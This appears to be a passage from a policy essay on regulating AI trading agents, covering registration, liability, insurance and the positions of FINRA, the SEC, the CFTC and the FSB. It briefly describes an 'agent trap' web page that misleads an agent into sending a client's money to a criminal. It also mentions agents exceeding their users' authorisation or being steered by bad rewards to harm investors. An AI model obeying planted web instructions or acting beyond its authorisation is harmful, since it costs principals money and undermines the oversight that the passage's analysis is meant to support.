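Compulsory registration for trading would be very close to the narrow bar. Both would shut out agents with no identifiable principal and let everyone else's agents speculate. The main difference is that the narrow bar would allow an ownerless agent to pay its bills, while a ban on all transactions with unregistered agents wouldn't.

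A register is useful only if the person named in it has to pay for the harm, and that is hard to arrange. Suppose an agent reads a web page that a criminal has designed to mislead AI systems (an "agent trap", in Tomašev and colleagues' term) and then sends the criminal $40,000 of a client's money. The developer may have left the model too easy to fool, the provider may have left out a check, and the principal may have given a careless instruction. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, and investigators may not be able to tell which one applied.

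A simple solution is to make the registered principal pay the victim first, then let the principal recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim then has only one person to sue. But this would be hard on a principal who was an ordinary customer, had done nothing wrong, and couldn't afford to sue an AI company. When the principal is an ordinary customer, it might be fairer to make the provider pay first.

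Sometimes no single agent is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This could work when one firm runs all the agents. It is less convincing when the agents belong to strangers, because the group may not have directors or a bank account as a company does.

Insurance could ensure there is money to pay victims. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 a year, and an insurer might charge $300. A more reckless agent would cost more to insure, so its principal would have a reason to choose a safer one. An insurer might also refuse to cover any agent without a spending limit, which would impose a cap without a regulator.

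The policy shouldn't cover the principal's own trading losses. If it did, she could tell her agent to bet everything, keep any winnings and have the insurer cover any losses. Insurance therefore doesn't address the evidence that people who trade often tend to lose money.

Insurers also struggle with harm that happens to many customers at once. Car insurance works partly because one driver's crash doesn't make the others crash. If an insurer covered 10,000 of these agents, it would collect $3 million a year and expect to pay $2 million. But if all the agents ran on one model and a flaw in it led just 500 of them to cause $200,000 of damage each, the claims would come to $100 million.

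Registration, liability and insurance are a strong answer to the worry about agents that nobody controls, at least where someone checks the register. They also discourage fraud, but they don't reduce wasteful speculation and do little about herding. If 10,000 agents sell the same share and the price falls by 5%, a court would struggle to decide which of them owed the other shareholders anything.

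### Relying on existing rules

The least disruptive option is to write no special rules for agents and rely on technology-neutral ones, which apply whatever tools a firm uses. FINRA has taken this approach so far. Its 2026 report lists risks particular to AI agents, such as going beyond what the user authorised or taking so many steps that nobody can explain the result. Another risk is that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, which is close to the worry about agents told only to make money. FINRA suggests that firms consider tracking and restricting what agents do, and deciding where a person should step in, but it doesn't require any particular limit.

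Some firms are looking at agents with a good deal of freedom. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, describes six types of agent that the industry is beginning to explore. One of them, the trade execution agent, analyses the market, comes up with a strategy and carries it out. He says his observations create no new legal requirements.

Technology-neutral rules work best when a regulated firm runs the agent. They work less well when a customer connects her own agent, because the broker says it doesn't supervise the agent and the AI developer usually isn't a regulated financial firm. Foster and Sherman's letter of 23 June is mostly about this gap. Its thirteen questions include when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether anyone must act in the customer's best interest, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

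They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025. They asked for written answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't seem to have published any.

The SEC held a public roundtable on "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI, on 9 November. EconoTimes' *SEC to Weigh Data Use and Risks* (2026) says the subject was how investors and markets use machine-readable data. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, saw an extraordinary chance to make markets more efficient, as long as the data was sound. These topics are reasonable to discuss, but they don't settle who is responsible for a customer's agent.

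The CFTC (2026) devoted the first of a new series of public forums, on 28 October, to AI and "agentic finance". One session covered which CFTC requirements apply when an agent acts for someone else. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) notes that the agenda announced no regulatory decision.

Selig seems to want some rules, but not many. At the forum he mentioned the risks of agents, but also said they could give small traders and businesses the kind of risk management that large institutions have. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for ideas. He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice, according to Risk.net's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. By early December, the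 CFTC had apparently not proposed any rules specifically for trading agents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the major economies, has gone furthest in describing good practice. In June it asked for comments on twelve practices for financial firms that use AI. They cover governance, AI development and use, cyber risk and outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards.

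The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its recommendations in October. It asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, a broker might let an agent buy up to $1,000 of large companies' shares on its own but require it to get a person's approval before its first options trade. The recommendations bind firms only if national regulators adopt them.

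People can't approve every transaction, however. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) describes the June draft as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that software monitor every transaction, temporarily hold suspicious ones and pass only the hardest cases to people. If the software is wrong, a temporary hold does less harm than a refusal, but it could still be expensive for someone who needs a hedge during a crash.

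Breeden is more doubtful than FINRA that existing rules will be enough. She thinks it is probably unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes, and she says regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient. Britain's finance ministry plans to consult on how payment services rules should change when AI agents make payments.

Her doubts seem justified. Existing rules work well against ordinary misconduct by firms that regulators already supervise. They don't cover an agent that trades from its own wallet, and they barely address collusion without an agreement or thousands of customers whose agents lawfully make the same trade.

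None of these authorities appears to have proposed separating speculation from transactions that meet a need. The FSB's triggers depend on risk, and the limits that Foster and Sherman asked about depend on amounts. Breeden treats agents that trade and agents that shop as separate problems, but she divides them by market rather than purpose, so buying an index fund for a saver would count as trading and buying concert tickets to resell would count as shopping.

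The CFTC's position limits already distinguish hedging from speculation, but only for very large futures positions, and they treat a farmer's AI agent the same as the farmer.
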